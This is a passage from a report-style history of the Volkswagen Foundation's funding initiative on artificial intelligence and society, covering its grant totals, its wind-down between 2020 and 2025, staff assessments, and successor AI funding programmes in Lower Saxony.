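If all 48 planning grants and 21 full grants had reached their maximum, they would have cost €38.7 million. The foundation spent about 93 per cent of that, and the typical grant was close to the maximum. Planning grants in the first two rounds averaged about €142,000, slightly more than applicants' average request of €134,000, so asking for less money does not seem to have improved a team's chances.

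## How the initiative ended, 2020 to 2025

The initiative's last deadline for full grants passed in October 2020, and the Volkswagen Foundation announced the last seven winners in late 2021. It held a closing symposium on 23 and 24 April 2025. The foundation now lists the initiative as completed but gives no closing date.

Some of the research probably continued after the symposium. When the Volkswagen Foundation announced the last seven projects, it expected them to run for three to four years. The four-year Bonn project on AI in science could have lasted until about the end of 2025. The University of Bonn (2021) planned a monograph and an edited volume on the project's results for 2026.

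The foundation has also given two different lengths for the initiative. In the introduction to an interview with its staff members Ulrike Bischler and Miriam Reinhart, published on 15 July 2025, it refers both to five years of support and to "seven years of project funding". Seven years is the time from the first call in 2018 to the symposium. Five years probably means the calendar years 2017 to 2021, from the board's decision to the last awards. If so, "support" is misleading, because the teams were still spending their grants for several years afterwards.

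### The new strategy and the missing update

The foundation does not seem to have published a decision to close the AI initiative specifically. The closest is a general decision from December 2020, when the trustees adopted a new funding strategy. In *aufbruch*, the foundation's 2021 brochure about the strategy, the head of funding, Henrike Hartmann, said that the trustees had decided to let some initiatives run out. Others could continue once the foundation had "sharpened" them a little. She did not say which initiatives were in which group.

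The strategy followed a change of leadership and an outside review. Georg Schütte became secretary general, the head of the foundation's staff, in January 2020, after ten years as a state secretary in the federal research ministry. In June 2020 an international panel presented the trustees with its evaluation of the whole foundation, which had been under way in 2019. Schütte said the panel's feedback had helped persuade the foundation to rethink its strategy and run fewer programmes. The foundation was already moving away from funding particular topics, so a single-topic programme was an obvious candidate for closure.

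However, AI fitted the new strategy well. The foundation now divided its funding into exploratory research, the transformation of society, and the workings of science itself. It gave AI as its first example of a transformation, ahead of climate change. It also wanted projects on transformation to involve people from outside research and develop practical options for society. The AI initiative had funded only universities and research institutes, so outside involvement may have been one of the points that needed sharpening.

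In late 2021 the foundation announced that it would update the initiative's content in 2022. This supports this reading, since it would hardly have announced an update to a programme it had already decided to close. But the deadlines of 2020 were the last, so the update did not lead to another call. The foundation mentions the plan neither on the programme's page nor in the 2025 interview. It may have dropped the update or moved the topic into other programmes.

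Bischler said a separate initiative was "no longer necessarily needed" because AI had reached the heart of science and society. The foundation may have already thought this in 2022, but she said it three years later and did not connect it with the update.

Money is another possible reason. In the brochure, Schütte answered "a clear no" when asked whether low interest rates would reduce the foundation's funding, and he denied that the reorganisation was meant to save money. But he said this before a bad year for the foundation's investments, when its capital fell from €3.9 billion (VolkswagenStiftung, *status 2021*) to €3.4 billion (VolkswagenStiftung, *status 2022*, 2023). That loss could have made the foundation more cautious about reopening the programme, though this is only a guess from the timing.

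The trustees adopted the strategy two months after the October 2020 application deadline but still funded seven new projects from that round, in line with Hartmann's assurance that the foundation would not end programmes abruptly.

### The kick-off, the conference and the closing symposium

After the November 2019 kick-off, the foundation brought its grantees together at two more large meetings. The conference "AI and the Future of Societies", at Herrenhausen Palace in October 2022, was the first held after the foundation had chosen all 21 large projects.

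In DeLab's *The Herrenhausen Conference* (2022), a Göttingen team that studied online debate described speaking at the conference. Their talk came at the end of a long day, but the audience still asked challenging questions about computing as well as ethics and society. These questions are a small sign of the exchange between disciplines that the foundation had hoped for in 2017. The team also heard that another such conference might be held in 2024, but the next large meeting for grantees seems to have been the closing symposium in April 2025.

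The preliminary programme for the symposium, the Volkswagen Foundation's *AI and the Society of the Future* (2025), lists 15 project talks. Seven are on the projects of the last round. The other eight probably covered the second round, because they include the Mannheim project on smart cities and match the number of full grants in that round. None of the five named winners of the first round is on the list. The "Social Media Companion" is also missing, which makes it more likely to have been the first round's unnamed sixth project.

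Public communication was the largest subject, with five talks, including the one on AI in local newsrooms. Only two were about education and science. At a poster session, the foundation planned to ask the teams what obstacles they had met, how they had dealt with them, and what effect they had achieved so far in research and society. Bischler and Reinhart did not report the answers in their interview three months later, though these could have shown a good deal about how well the mixed teams worked.

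Zeppelin University's *Final Symposium "AI and the society of the future"* (2025) reports that Florian Muhle of Zeppelin University and Matthias Orlikowski of Bielefeld University presented the final report of "Bots Building Bridges" at the symposium. The project dealt with systems that monitor and support political discussion online. The university's short notice does not include the report's findings.

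The accounts from Göttingen and Zeppelin University are favourable, but grantees have little reason to criticise their funder in public. The panel that evaluated the foundation was more independent, but it finished in June 2020, when only the first-round projects could have been running, so it could not have judged the initiative's results.

### What the foundation's staff said in 2025

In the interview, Tina Walsweer asked her colleagues whether the initiative had achieved its aim of promoting the responsible development of AI. Bischler answered, "we can definitely say yes". She said the first teams had formed at the Einbeck workshop of 2017, later rounds had no shortage of qualified teams, and the foundation had built a community that joined technology and society.

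This is evidence that researchers worked together, one of the foundation's aims, but weaker evidence about the development of AI. Bischler gave examples of useful inventions, such as the flashing cup, but did not say whether any company or public body had adopted any of them.

She said that many of the detailed research findings were already outdated when the teams presented them, because the software or its uses had changed so quickly. She expected the broader findings to last longer, such as those on ethics, user training and methods for working across disciplines.

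The timetable made this problem hard to avoid. Teams in the last round had to submit their pre-proposals by October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and they spoke at the symposium four and a half years after that deadline. Reinhart said the social effect of such systems was hardly foreseeable in 2018. The freedom to add new topics must have helped, but a team that had planned to test one program could not easily start again with another.

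Bischler also said that the initiative's main themes had hardly changed since 2018 and were just as pressing. This is compatible with her remark about outdated results. When courts replace a program that predicts reoffending, a study of its accuracy loses much of its value, but the courts will still need to know whether judges defer too readily to the new one.

According to Bischler, experts praised the foundation for taking up the subject early but criticised the initiative's short duration. Many wanted longer-term funding that could create lasting research structures. She did not say who the experts were or whether they had held grants. She replied that other funders were already active by the time the initiative ended, and that it had "helped to set the direction that others later took up".

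That reply is consistent with the foundation's 2021 strategy, in which it said it would start pilot projects and prepare the way for wider funding by others. Hartmann called this swimming "ahead of the wave". But the foundation also promised in that strategy to make lasting changes to research structures, which is close to what the critics found missing. When a mixed team's grant ends, the computer scientist and the sociologist may each find it easier to fund separate work than another joint project.

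Longer funding might also have reduced the problem of outdated results if the foundation had given it to permanent groups, which can take up new questions when the technology changes. A project team has to finish the work it promised, so a longer project with a fixed plan would have made the problem worse.

Bischler did not name any funder that had followed the foundation's lead. Other German funders do pay for AI research. In April 2026, for example, the German Research Foundation (DFG) announced 15 more research groups on AI methods after its third round of calls (DFG, 2026). But that programme does not continue the foundation's initiative, because it is about methods rather than society.

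One DFG-funded group comes closer to the initiative's subject. According to Universität Göttingen's *Presseinformationen*, the computer scientist Alireza Modirshanechi will study how much control people want to keep when they leave decisions to AI. His funding comes from the Emmy Noether programme, which prepares individual researchers for a professorship and so serves a different purpose from grants for mixed teams.

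### Later funding for AI

Bischler said the foundation had broadened its AI funding rather than stopped it. She pointed to a research centre for science communication in Tübingen that focuses on AI. In August 2024 the foundation also held a theme week on the ethics of AI research and of using AI in research. Scholars could propose symposia for it.

Reinhart mentioned larger sums, from zukunft.niedersachsen, the foundation's joint programme with the state of Lower Saxony. According to the Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Wissenschaft und Kultur, this programme replaced the Niedersächsisches Vorab in February 2023. It supports research networks on AI in healthcare and agriculture, and since 2025 it has also offered money for new AI research groups. These groups differ from the teams in the initiative in almost every respect:

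| | Full grant in the initiative | AI research group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A team of up to five working groups | One postdoctoral researcher, who usually hires three or four doctoral students |
| Location | Anywhere in Germany, with partners abroad | Lower Saxony, with partners abroad |
| Subject | Effects of AI on society | AI methods and their use |
| Maximum sum | €1.5 million | €2 million, plus up to 10 per cent for international cooperation |
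| Length | Up to four years | Five years |
| Overheads | None | Flat rate of 10 per cent |
| Final decision | The foundation's trustees | The state's science ministry |

The state wants to attract promising researchers and train AI specialists for its universities, companies and public administration. The first call, zukunft.niedersachsen's *KI-Forschungsgruppen Niedersachsen* (2025), focused mainly on computer science and related fields. Cooperation between disciplines was welcome but not required. Applicants had to show that they could obtain the data they needed, because the programme partly aimed to use large existing datasets.

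The first call closed on 30 September 2025 and attracted 52 applications, of which five succeeded, according to *Marcel Wever Secures Funding for AI Research Group*, an announcement by L3S, a research centre in Hanover. The success rate, just under 10 per cent, was about the same as for full grants in the initiative's second round. One of the winners, Marcel Wever, will look for ways to make large AI models use less energy. Another, the Göttingen physicist Timo Janßen, will receive about €1.8 million to develop AI for simulations in high-energy physics.

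Judging by these short descriptions, neither project would have qualified for the initiative. Wever is mainly developing AI, though with an environmental benefit, and Janßen will use AI as a tool for physics. The new programme is therefore a poor substitute for the old one, even though its grants are larger. It offers little to, for example, a lawyer and a computer scientist in Munich who want to study automated decisions together.

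A second call opened in August 2026, with €10 million available and a deadline of 28 January 2027. In the new guidelines, zukunft.niedersachsen no longer names computer science as the main focus and asks reviewers to consider a project's "academic or societal impact". A social scientist with thorough knowledge of AI methods could therefore apply. However, the impact criterion concerns the benefits of the project itself, not the effects of AI on society.

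The joint programme also continues to fund AI outside these calls. According to zukunft.niedersachsen's *Mehr als 51 Mio. Euro für Forschung in Niedersachsen* (2026), it provided €550,000 in November 2026 for universities in Braunschweig and Hanover to develop robots that can respond to unexpected situations largely on their own, for example when taking apart products for recycling. The announcement describes this as research on cooperation between people and robots but mentions no partners from ethics, law or the social sciences, the fields that engineers had asked for at the 2016 robotics workshop.
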